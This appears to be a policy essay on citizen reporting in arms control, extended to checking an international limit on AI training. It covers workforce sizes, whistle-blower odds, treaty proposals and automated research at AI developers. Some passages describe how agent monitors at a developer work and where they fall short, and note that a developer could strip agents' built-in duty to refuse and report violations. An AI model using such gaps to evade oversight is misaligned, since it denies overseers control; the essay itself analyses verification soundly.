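In *What if the smartphone in your pocket was also a radiation detector?* (2026), Andrew Longman and Ephraim Fischbach propose to overcome the weak signal by putting a gamma-ray spectrometer, which can distinguish one radioactive material from another, into every phone for a few dollars each. The phones would send anonymous readings to a central computer, which would learn the normal background radiation everywhere and look for changes. Longman and Fischbach think the system would begin to work with tens of millions of phones, because it needs several readings within a few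 metres of the source. DARPA tested about 1,000 networked detectors around 2016.

They accept that the network would miss many kinds of hidden bomb, but argue that heavy shielding is hard to move and that smugglers make mistakes. This argument is reasonable for catching someone who carries plutonium through a crowded city. It is much weaker for checking a treaty, because a government can ban phones from a weapons plant and keep the public hundreds of metres away, and adding more phones outside the fence would not make up for that.

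False alarms would also be a problem. If 10 million phones each gave one a year, the computer would receive about 27,000 a day. It could discard any alarm that other phones nearby did not confirm, but those phones could also detect radiation from many harmless sources, including granite steps and patients who have had radioactive treatment.

Smartphones can sense earthquakes, but the treaty banning nuclear tests already has a worldwide network of seismic stations. MyShake, an app released by the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, could recognise a magnitude 5 earthquake within about 10 kilometres. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, registered only about magnitude 4, yet seismic stations thousands of kilometres away detected it. Phones might help to locate a blast near a town, but governments usually test in remote places.

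### Satellite pictures and social media

Volunteers can also search satellite images, working from home or from another country. After Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in March 2014, about 8 million people tagged possible wreckage in images that the company DigitalGlobe put online. They did not find the aircraft. The first images covered the wrong sea, so the search was a poor test of the volunteers' ability to spot wreckage, but it does show that a crowd cannot make up for searching in the wrong place. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, part of the Middlebury Institute at Monterey, later tried tagging with invited experts on a website called Geo4Nonpro. Experts are better than the public at telling a missile factory from an ordinary one, but there are far fewer of them.

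Small teams at Monterey have had more success. Gottemoeller described how a student there, Tamara Patton, used Google Earth, trigonometry and a free drawing program to build three-dimensional models of Pakistan's plutonium complex at Khushab. The size of a reactor's cooling equipment helps analysts estimate the reactor's power, and so how much plutonium it can make. In 2021 Decker Eveleth, a researcher at the centre, used commercial satellite images to find 119 apparent missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen in China, without a tip from anyone in the country. Building the silos broke no treaty, and satellites have always been good at detecting such large construction.

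Social media can show events that satellites miss. Gottemoeller's example was Laila Shereen Sakr, a doctoral student who collected Arabic tweets during the 2011 war in Libya. Certain words had surged shortly before the town of Zawiya fell, and when a similar surge appeared, she predicted the fall of Tripoli to within a few hours. But very few people would write about a secret weapons plant, compared with the thousands who wrote about that war as it happened.

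Analysts can also misread what they find. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites a study, based partly on Chinese online material, that concluded China might have 3,000 nuclear weapons, when most outside estimates were a few hundred. It also cites postings that revealed reliable new information about Chinese missile vehicles. The companies that hold the posts can cut off researchers' access. Twitter tightened its access rules in 2012 and ended free access for researchers in 2023.

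### What the Nuclear Threat Initiative recommended

In 2014 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, published the conclusions of an expert group that included several US officials. The group divided societal verification into four models, based on whether other countries only observe or also ask people for help, and whether the government being examined agrees.

| Model | Agreement needed from the government | Example |
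|---|---|---|
| National observation | None | Key specialists change how often they publish |
| National mobilization | None, but outsiders need contact with its people | Residents report vehicles that carry nuclear weapons |
| Cooperative observation | It accepts observation as part of a treaty | Routine environmental data reveal a nuclear test |
| Cooperative mobilization | It asks its own citizens to help | Citizens watch enrichment plants and new buildings |

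The group thought governments could begin national observation almost at once. It expected cooperative mobilization to give the most confidence but to be possible only in the long term, because it required so much trust. It also pointed out that countries with that much trust in one another might not want strict verification.

It described the main obstacles as organisational. Governments had not decided which agency should handle public data, or what to do if outside experts disagreed with official conclusions. It recommended trials with allies, rules on privacy, and regular contact with independent analysts.

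### Fakes, frightened volunteers and Al-Sayed's objection

A government can plant false evidence as well as hide true evidence. In July 2014 Russia's defence ministry published satellite pictures meant to show that Ukraine had shot down Malaysia Airlines flight 17. Two years later, researchers at the Monterey centre examined the image files and concluded that someone had altered them. The researchers knew who had issued the pictures and could compare them with commercial images of the same place. Thousands of anonymous phone readings would be harder to check, especially if a government controlled the phones.

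Crowdsourced analysis can be wrong even when the participants are honest. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, people online studied photographs of the crowd and wrongly identified several people as suspects. A similar mistake about treaty compliance could cause a diplomatic crisis and endanger whoever took the photograph.

Gottemoeller said that a network of tablets would have to protect its owners' identities and that citizens who reported violations might come to harm, according to Physics Today's *Key US official calls for new technologies to better verify nuclear pacts* (2014). The State Department also asked JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, to study whether such information could be authoritative. Protecting volunteers can conflict with making their information authoritative, because a radiation reading is useless without a time and a place, and those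 details can identify the person who took it. Police could also treat a citizen who helped foreign analysts as a spy.

Phones are unevenly distributed as well. The Nuclear Threat Initiative expected most reports to come from cities, but the places that most interest inspectors might be remote. The system would also work best in countries where people can photograph a suspicious building without being arrested, so it would repeat the old imbalance between open and closed countries.

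Sara Al-Sayed makes a more basic criticism in *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control* (2022), rejecting the assumption that more transparency will almost surely make the world safer from nuclear weapons. She argues that prominent recent efforts have departed from the spirit of the scientists' peace movement that began societal verification. In her view, these efforts have been co-opted by states to serve American and Western interests and have done little to reduce nuclear danger.

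The Chinese silos partly support her objection. After the Federation of American Scientists found a second silo field in July 2021, the US military command responsible for nuclear weapons said publicly that the discoveries confirmed its warnings of a growing threat. Information that could have encouraged arms control also helped the case for more American weapons. But this does not show that secrecy would have been safer, since American intelligence very probably knew about the silos already. Publication at least let people outside the government check its claims. Her objection is strongest as a warning about whom the analysts study. If they mostly watch Washington's rivals, their work is much closer to intelligence gathering than to citizens holding their own governments to a treaty.

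### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Official bodies now use open sources routinely. The International Atomic Energy Agency studies commercial satellite images and published material alongside its inspectors' findings. It came to depend on the images much more after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and Iran kept inspectors out of the damaged plants. Satellites could show vehicles and repairs around tunnel entrances, but not what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which fits into containers small enough to move by lorry. A year later, Longman and Fischbach wrote that intelligence services were still searching for Iran's nuclear material.

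The same war showed how quickly fabricated evidence can spread. BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking unit, reported in June 2025 that the three most viewed fake videos of the conflict it had found had more than 100 million views in total. Some people had made such videos with artificial intelligence, and others had reused old footage. Analysts can often expose a fake by comparing it with satellite images or other pictures of the same street. This is harder with footage from inside a secret laboratory, because there may be no other pictures to compare it with.

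Access to satellite images also depends on governments. In March 2025 the United States briefly suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images supplied through an official American programme. A 1996 American law prevents the country's companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those available elsewhere. Until 2020 regulators set the limit at two metres, too coarse to make out most vehicles. Independent analysts can turn to companies in other countries, but a government that licenses the main suppliers can still make some places harder to examine.

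### Reaching what insiders know

Lewis Bohn had wanted to detect violations through what people know. Most methods since 2010 examine places and objects instead, as satellites do, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative made this change deliberately. Its version of societal verification would not rely on "the tasking of citizens to become whistleblowers or amateur spies". Its fourth model mentioned legal protection for insiders, but the group thought this protection must exclude anyone who disclosed classified information. A government would presumably classify everything about a secret missile factory, so the exclusion would cover almost everyone who could report it.

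Insiders sometimes put what they know online by accident. In 2021 the investigative group Bellingcat found online flashcards that American soldiers had used to memorise security procedures at bases in Europe. Some indicated which shelters had vaults with nuclear weapons in them, which no satellite image could have shown. But these soldiers were part of a large, routine and lawful operation, and a small group that knows it is breaking a treaty is likely to be more careful.

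Insiders may find phones more useful for sending messages than as sensors. A machinist with an encrypted messaging app can reach a foreign inspectorate in seconds, without posting a letter or visiting one of Bohn's telephone offices. But the police may notice the app or search her phone. She also still needs a reason to believe someone will act on her message, and somewhere safe to go if the government identifies her.

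## How many people would know of a violation of an AI agreement

Satellites and phones would do little to check a limit on artificial intelligence (AI). Developers train AI models in data centres, which look much the same from outside whatever their computers are doing. Inspectors would therefore depend heavily on people who know what happens inside, as Lewis Bohn's inspectors would have.

No treaty appears to limit AI development yet, but in June 2026 Anthropic, a leading American developer and the maker of the Claude models, called for a verifiable way to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced work worldwide. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company wanted several developers in several countries to take part, because a pause by one of them would only change who was ahead.

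### What an agreement might forbid

An agreement could limit the scale of training, which developers measure by the number of calculations it takes to produce a model. California's 2025 law on advanced AI covers models that take more than 10²⁶ calculations, and an agreement might use that number as a ceiling. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training. To reach the ceiling in 100 days, a developer would need:

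- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 100 days = about 29,000 chips
- 29,000 chips × 1.4 kilowatts each, with cooling = about 40 megawatts

That is enough electricity for about 30,000 American homes, so chip sellers, builders and a power company would all have to be involved. A developer willing to take a year could use about 8,000 chips. As with nuclear weapons, fewer people would know of a violation if the limit were stricter. With a ceiling of 10²⁴ calculations, 290 chips in a single room could reach the limit in 100 days.

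An agreement could also restrict automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of developing their successors. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic says this could make increasingly capable systems harder to understand or control. Such research needs no special building, and it is hard to say exactly which work would be forbidden.

An outside review of Anthropic illustrates the difficulty. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, a non-profit research group, spent 11 weeks studying the company's AI research with access to confidential data and staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning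 threshold. If reviewers with that much access could not be sure, an engineer who saw only a small part of the work would struggle to decide whether she had anything to report.

### Seeing the work and recognising a violation

Most of the people who saw any sign of a banned training run would be builders and suppliers. In 2025 several thousand construction workers worked on a single data centre for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. An electrician there might know how much power the data centre could draw, and a chip seller would know how many chips the owner had bought. But a developer can use the same machines to train a banned model or to answer customers' questions, so these facts alone would not reveal a violation.

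Power engineers might be able to tell a large training run from other computing, because its power demand rises and falls sharply as thousands of chips start and stop together. But developers can smooth these swings with batteries or software, and a lawful run below the agreement's ceiling produces them too.

Infrastructure engineers, who assign chips to jobs, could work out the size of a run from the number of chips and days it used. Researchers on the project would know what they were training. A developer could still give each stage of a long run a different project name, so that most engineers would see only a stage within the limit. Outsiders could not count training runs by counting products. For example, between July and October 2026 Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released when METR published its findings.

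Melman's idea of listing every secret site could help here. If governments had to register each large training run by place, date and project name, an engineer could spot a violation by noticing that her project was missing from the register, without having to add up calculations.

A register would not help with a cap on automated research, because each employee sees mainly her own tasks. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research in August 2026. The company based this estimate on about 15,000 tasks drawn from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A company could exceed a 25 per cent cap without any employee noticing a change in her own job. The few people who compiled the figures would know, and a company could choose them for their loyalty.

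### The size of the workforce

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to the company's IPO filing, cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that about 56 per cent of Anthropic's staff were technical, which would be roughly 3,000 people.

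Contributor lists on technical reports give another rough measure. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, named about 200 people on the report for its V3 model in December 2024, including some who labelled data or handled business matters. Google named more than 3,000 on its 2025 report for Gemini 2.5. The difference may partly reflect how generously each company shares credit. Neither list shows who knew the scale of the training.

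| Programme or developer | People | People closer to the secret work |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,000 at its peak | A few dozen knew its full extent |
| Soviet biological weapons | About 60,000 | 30 of 4,200 at one institute had full clearance |
| Israel's Dimona centre | About 2,700 | About 150 could enter the weapons plant |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 5,300 | About 3,000 technical staff |
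| Google's Gemini 2.5, 2025 | More than 3,000 named | Not known |
| DeepSeek's V3, 2024 | About 200 named | Not known |

The AI figures count people doing lawful work, and a secret project inside one of these companies would need only some of those people. DeepSeek's list suggests that a few hundred people can produce an advanced model, although they rely on chips and published research from many others.

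### The chance of a report

Suppose 500 people, about a sixth of Anthropic's technical staff, recognise a violation. If each decides independently whether to report it, the formula applied earlier to weapons workers gives the chance that at least one of the 500 will.

| People who recognise the violation | Each has a 0.01% chance of reporting | Each has a 0.1% chance | Each has a 0.8% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
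| 50 | 0.5% | 5% | 33% |
| 200 | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| 500 | 5% | 39% | 98% |
| 3,000 | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |

If each person has a one in 10,000 chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report is about 5 per cent with 500 AI workers and 98 per cent with Melman's 40,000 missile workers. For 500 workers to reach 98 per cent, each would need about a one in 125 chance of reporting, which is about 80 times higher.

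A chance that high is not absurd. Mordechai Vanunu was one of about 150 people with access to Dimona's weapons plant, and one person in 150 is 0.7 per cent. But that figure is probably too high, because more than 150 people must have had access over twenty years, and I chose his case only because he spoke.

The comparison also overstates how many people in the missile programme were informed, because it counts all 40,000 workers. Researchers who adjust a training run usually need to know roughly how large it is, so a larger share of the AI workforce than of the missile workforce might recognise a violation of a limit on training. But even senior researchers might be unable to tell whether a cap on automated research had been violated.

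### A group that inspectors could know by name

Inspectors could question everyone in a group this small, whereas Bohn's inspectors would have had to take a sample. Sixty interviewers, each seeing two people a week, could interview Anthropic's 3,000 technical staff in about six months. They would not need to identify beforehand the 500 who knew about a violation, and the company could not tell from the list of interviews who had reported it.

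AI researchers also work in relatively few places. Anthropic's staff are mostly in San Francisco, according to *Mỹ*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong that draws on CNN. The research group MacroPolo found that 42 per cent of top-tier AI researchers, defined as those with papers accepted for a leading AI conference in 2022, worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China. An inspectorate with access to those two countries could have reached most of these researchers.

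Former employees take what they know with them and may speak more freely than current ones. But few people leave Anthropic, according to Andrew Benson, whose firm tracks shares in private companies. Tiền Phong quotes him as saying that employees understand what they would be giving up. About 96 per cent of them hold company stock worth more than a million dollars.

Even so, most of them are new. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there about nine months (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*, 2026). His estimate is plausible because the company tripled in size in a year (华尔街见闻, *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*), so at least two-thirds of the staff must have arrived in that time. New employees probably still have friends at other developers, but they know less about what their own company did before they joined.

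AI researchers have become less likely to move between countries. MacroPolo found that the share of top researchers working abroad fell from 55 per cent in 2019 to 42 per cent in 2022. A 2025 Hoover Institution study found that more than half of the people who had written DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the same year that Chinese authorities had told leading researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Most of the weapons insiders who made disclosures did so while abroad, so such travel limits would remove one of the main opportunities for AI researchers to disclose a violation.

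Joseph Rotblat's register of scientists would be more practical for AI than for nuclear weapons, because it could be much shorter. If 30 of the 500 best-known researchers left their jobs and stopped answering messages, their former colleagues would probably notice. But leading developers already publish little about their most important work, so a lack of papers from their researchers would reveal nothing. A company could also run a secret project with people who stayed at their usual desks.

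A security office can also screen 500 people far more thoroughly than 40,000, and can more easily restrict their travel and search their messages after a leak. If screening made each of the 500 only a tenth as likely to report, the 98 per cent chance of a report would fall to about 33 per cent.

### When AI agents do the work

AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step direction, now do much of the work that colleagues would once have done and could have talked about. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, rates the company's research tasks on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic's model Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August. By August it was at least "collaborating" on more than 90 per cent, and about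 30,000 agents were working at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform.

At the "leads" level, Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, so someone could still tell an inspector what each task was for. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

Anthropic produced these figures about itself. It used Claude models to research how staff did the tasks and another Claude model to rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk and that there is no standard method. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to look highly automated, since it filed to sell shares about five weeks later.

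Newer figures support this, though they also come from the company. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August agents working under employees' direction worked six times as many hours as the employees. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express. The six-to-one figure leaves out fully autonomous agents, so it understates how much of the work agents do. In September Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

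The number of people at Anthropic who could witness a violation has grown so far, because the company kept hiring technical staff. But it hired fewer beginners, whose share of new technical staff fell from 27 per cent in early 2025 to 9 per cent in 2026. Beginners often write routine code and look for bugs, so they can come across things that senior staff did not mean to show them.

People also read less of the work closely. Wilmers and colleagues calculated that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic runs one system that checks every agent action on the platform before it happens and another that reviews the records afterwards. The second flags about 100,000 records a week, but only about 50 go to a person. Both systems look for dangerous behaviour by agents, and would not necessarily detect an employee using agents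 to break an agreement. One person could therefore supervise a banned experiment without any colleague having read the code.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a partial outside check. METR found that people still controlled the research but saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but this figure came from informal polls and interviews.

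A developer could use such gains to shrink a secret team instead of speeding up its work. Suppose 500 people would otherwise recognise the violation, and each has a 0.8 per cent chance of reporting it:

- If AI halved the team, the chance of a report would fall from 98 to 87 per cent.
- If the staff's twelvefold estimate applied to everyone, about 42 people would be enough, and the chance would fall to 29 per cent.

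The twelvefold estimate is probably too high for a whole project. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The people who make those contributions would be the last witnesses a developer could do without, and also the ones it would watch most carefully.

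Agents leave detailed records, which inspectors could use to replace some of the lost testimony. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August alone. Records like these could show who ordered a banned training run without anyone risking their career to report it. But the developer keeps the records, so it could delete or withhold them.

Anthropic invited METR in but turned down a few of its requests for data. It also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that what outsiders know about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. An agreement would have to give inspectors a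 right to the records and set penalties for destroying them.

Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This would add witnesses who, unlike most employees, could see the overall level of automation. A government that wanted to break an agreement would keep such evaluators out of its secret project, so the main evidence there would still be the staff and the records of their AI agents.

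## Whether AI workers would report, and to whom

AI workers have criticised their employers in public far more often than weapons workers did. Some have resigned, and at least one was ready to give up most of his wealth. But no worker in the well-known cases told a foreign organisation that their own government had broken an agreement, which is what a treaty inspectorate would need workers to do.

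### What AI workers have done

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and the agreement forbade people to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about $1.7 million. OpenAI dropped the demand after the news broke, and he kept his shares. His refusal shows that some people will accept a large loss to stay free to speak. But the agreement had stayed out of the news for years, so most of those who saw it had presumably signed and kept quiet.

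That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to provide an anonymous way to warn the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish people who went public with confidential information after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistle-blower laws were not enough because those laws deal with illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. A treaty would partly solve that problem by making some AI work illegal. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, and the only current employee to sign by name worked at Google DeepMind.

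Other people resigned, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024. They had led a team studying how to control AI systems more capable than people, and Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to products. Their departures added to concern about the company, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. But a resignation removes a potential witness. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern in which idealistic employees speak out, and the company breaks up their team and announces that the team's work is now everyone's responsibility. A company that did this before starting a banned project would have fewer employees able to recognise the project.

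In early 2026 nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The letter is the closest that large numbers of AI workers have come to siding against their government, but the signatories revealed no secrets, and Americans may lawfully criticise the Pentagon.

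The largest letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026. Its signatories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Signatories included staff at smaller firms such as Thinking Machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By early August there were 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

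### Why a signature is weak evidence

Signing this letter was lawful and, at some companies, fairly safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it himself. OpenAI published a statement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supporting work on ways to pace AI. Even so, nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names. Some may have valued their privacy, but people who are careful about signing a letter their employer likes will probably be more careful about accusing that employer of a crime.

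The signatories also addressed their own government. Someone can want Washington to slow AI down and still think a secret American project would be justified if China cheated first. William Evan's 1958 poll had a similar weakness, because it had no question specifically about cheating by the respondent's own government.

A public list of worried employees could even help a government cheat by showing it whom not to hire. Suppose that a pool of 10,000 researchers includes all 1,324 signatories, and that one signatory in 100 would report a secret project but nobody else would. If the government picks 200 people from the pool at random, the chance that at least one of them would report the project is about 23 per cent. If it leaves out everyone who signed by name, the chance falls to about 7 per cent.

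### Where a report can go today

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, protects some employees who report dangers. The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people. The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law, has an online channel for reports. None of the three provides for reports to an international inspectorate.

| Measure | Status | Who can use it | Who receives the report |
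|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks | Employer, state attorney general or federal authorities |
| EU AI Office channel | Open since November 2025 | People who work with or for a developer of general-purpose AI | European Commission |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Still pending in November 2026 | Current and former employees and contractors | Employer, federal authorities or Congress |

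SB 53's special protection probably leaves out infrastructure engineers, although they may be among the first to notice an oversized training run. Other California law would protect them if they reported a crime to American officials. A draft federal bill of June 2026 would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), but it is unclear whether that would affect protection for staff.

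The EU channel comes closest to what the planners of citizen reporting wanted, because it lets a French engineer report to an authority above her own government. Joseph Rotblat had cited European law as proof that states will accept such an authority. But the EU's whistle-blower rules do not override national laws on classified information, and its AI law exempts systems built solely for military or national security purposes. A secret state project would probably fall under both exceptions.

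Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. It would protect people who reveal violations of federal AI law, dangers to the public that a company has ignored, and security failures, including lapses that might let foreigners obtain American AI technology. The same law might therefore protect workers who reported a colleague for showing a training record to foreign inspectors.

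In September 2026 two senators proposed that the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff and guard against insiders, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Companies have good reason to vet staff, since a thief could copy a valuable model, but the same vetting would help a company choose people who would keep a banned project secret.

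### What treaty proposals would ask of staff

Researchers who design checks for AI agreements often include reports from staff, partly because many technical methods are not ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that countries could set up whistle-blower programmes and interviews in less than a year, while many other methods would need years of research. Their estimate does not cover whether anyone would use the programmes. They also want asylum for informants and a reporting channel that works under intense state surveillance, which seems hard to build in a year.

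*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, would protect whistle-blowers to expose and deter cheating. Its drafters expect that some people in a secret project will fear what they are building. They suggest that governments could pay informants, but worry that this would look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn's 1960 plan had included such rewards.

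*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts whistle-blowers in the same category as satellites, among the "national technical means" that a country can use without the other side's consent. This comparison is risky because a government that finds a rival paying its engineers for information will call it spying. Wasil and colleagues accept that a state could physically or digitally stop its employees from contacting anyone, and could keep a secret project small. They propose regular in-person interviews as a remedy, but these would require the state's consent.

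The most detailed design comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer regularly sends relevant employees to an office near its own that the inspectors have secured.
2. All visits last equally long, so the length of a visit does not give an informant away.
3. The employee reads what her employer has declared about her work, on a screen that neither the inspectors nor the employer can see.
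4. She tells the inspectors whether the declaration matches what she knows.

In the third step, the employee does not have to recognise a violation, which helps with one of the oldest problems in citizen reporting. If she ran a job on 5,000 chips and the declaration mentions 1,000, she can report the difference without knowing what the job was for. A developer might send impostors, so the inspectors would check visitors' identities against published papers and social media and test whether they knew what their jobs required. An impostor could also report the deception.

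Baker and colleagues still call the effectiveness of such programmes unclear. A government might divide up the work so well, and choose such loyal people, that everyone who knew about the violation would lie. They also point out that AI may reduce the number of people needed for a violation. As one possible response, they suggest requiring AI agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove that behaviour, but the person who did so could report it.

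Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, puts whistle-blowers first among eight ways to deal with covert projects. He would extend asylum to their families, which addresses the fear that police will punish relatives. He suggests that the researcher's own country could oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. His earlier report with Thiergart proposed interviews on neutral ground, which seems better, because inspectors learned little from the Iraqi scientists who refused to see them in private.

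The two newer proposals disagree about lie detectors. Scher would pay for research on them, because even a weak signal could prompt a closer look. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better ones, because governments could abuse them. Lewis Bohn's scheme showed that a weak test also casts suspicion on many honest people.

Scher also suggests two measures that do not depend on anyone volunteering. In the first, at least five employees from different divisions would regularly sign a statement that no banned research was under way. Anyone who knew otherwise would have to lie in writing or refuse to sign, and inspectors could ask why they refused. But the company could choose employees who knew nothing, whose signatures would be honest but worthless as evidence. In the second, leaders would announce that joining a banned project was a serious offence even under orders, as Ithiel de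 Sola Pool had hoped Khrushchev would. Scher cites as a precedent CIA director James Schlesinger's 1973 order that employees report activities outside the agency's legal authority. They responded with hundreds of pages, so such an order can work. However, they were reporting to their own director about things that had mostly happened under his predecessors.

Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission as an example of a reward scheme. It pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people shared $83 million after exposing misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch. An inspectorate would have no penalty to share unless the accused government paid one. The rewards would also have to be large to motivate engineers who already own shares worth millions.

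*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* reports that in at least 90 per cent of its cases, the informant worked for the organisation that had done wrong. An inspectorate would therefore do better to concentrate on the staff of AI developers than to advertise to the general public, as Melman had planned.

### An American engineer and a Chinese one

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit AI training runs, and an engineer in California learns of a secret American one. A 1996 law allows up to 15 years in prison for passing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. A 2016 law protects people who confidentially give such secrets to American officials or a lawyer to report a crime, but it does not mention international inspectors, so the treaty would have to protect reports to them. If her report stopped her company's main project, it could also wipe out much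 of the value of her shares.

Many of her colleagues would face additional risks. MacroPolo found that in 2022 about 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken one in the United States. A foreigner on a common type of work visa generally has 60 days to find another employer after losing a job. A Chinese citizen who reported an American violation to an inspectorate with Chinese staff might also be suspected of spying. If she reported a Chinese violation, the police might punish her parents in China.

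An engineer in China would be in more danger. Article 111 of the criminal code punishes giving state secrets or "intelligence" to organisations outside the country with up to life in prison, and another article allows the death penalty in the gravest cases. Courts interpret "intelligence" to include unpublished matters that affect national security, so the engineer could be convicted even if the government had not classified the project. China's state secrets law also restricts foreign travel by people who handle secrets, including for a time after they leave their jobs. Together with the warnings to leading AI researchers about visiting the United States, these restrictions would remove the chance to report from abroad, which most weapons insiders used.

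Loyalty might keep people quiet in both the United States and China. Willison notes that Amodei, who signed the July letter, also warned of authoritarian governments building AI models more powerful than American ones. An employee who shares that fear may expect her report to help China. A Chinese engineer may think that a limit on training would preserve the American lead, particularly after years of American restrictions on chip sales. Many Germans resented the Treaty of Versailles for a similar reason.

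Chinese scientists share some of these worries. Andrew Yao, one of the country's best-known computer scientists, has signed joint statements with Western researchers about the dangers of advanced AI. But staff at Chinese developers do not appear to have published anything like the American letters. An agreement that relied on volunteers would probably expose American violations more readily than Chinese ones, much as Melman's plan would have done. Compulsory visits under Baker and colleagues' design would be fairer, since both countries could have the same quota, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for missile inspections under the INF Treaty.

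### Is AI an easier case than nuclear weapons?

A worker on a secret missile could believe that it made her family safer. An AI engineer would find this harder to believe about a system that its developers might lose control of, because an accident would endanger their country along with everyone else's. Reporting would then protect the engineer's own country, so loyalty would be a reason to report. AI companies also have a tradition of open disagreement that closed weapons institutes lacked, and inspectors could draw up a fairly complete list of the people worth interviewing.

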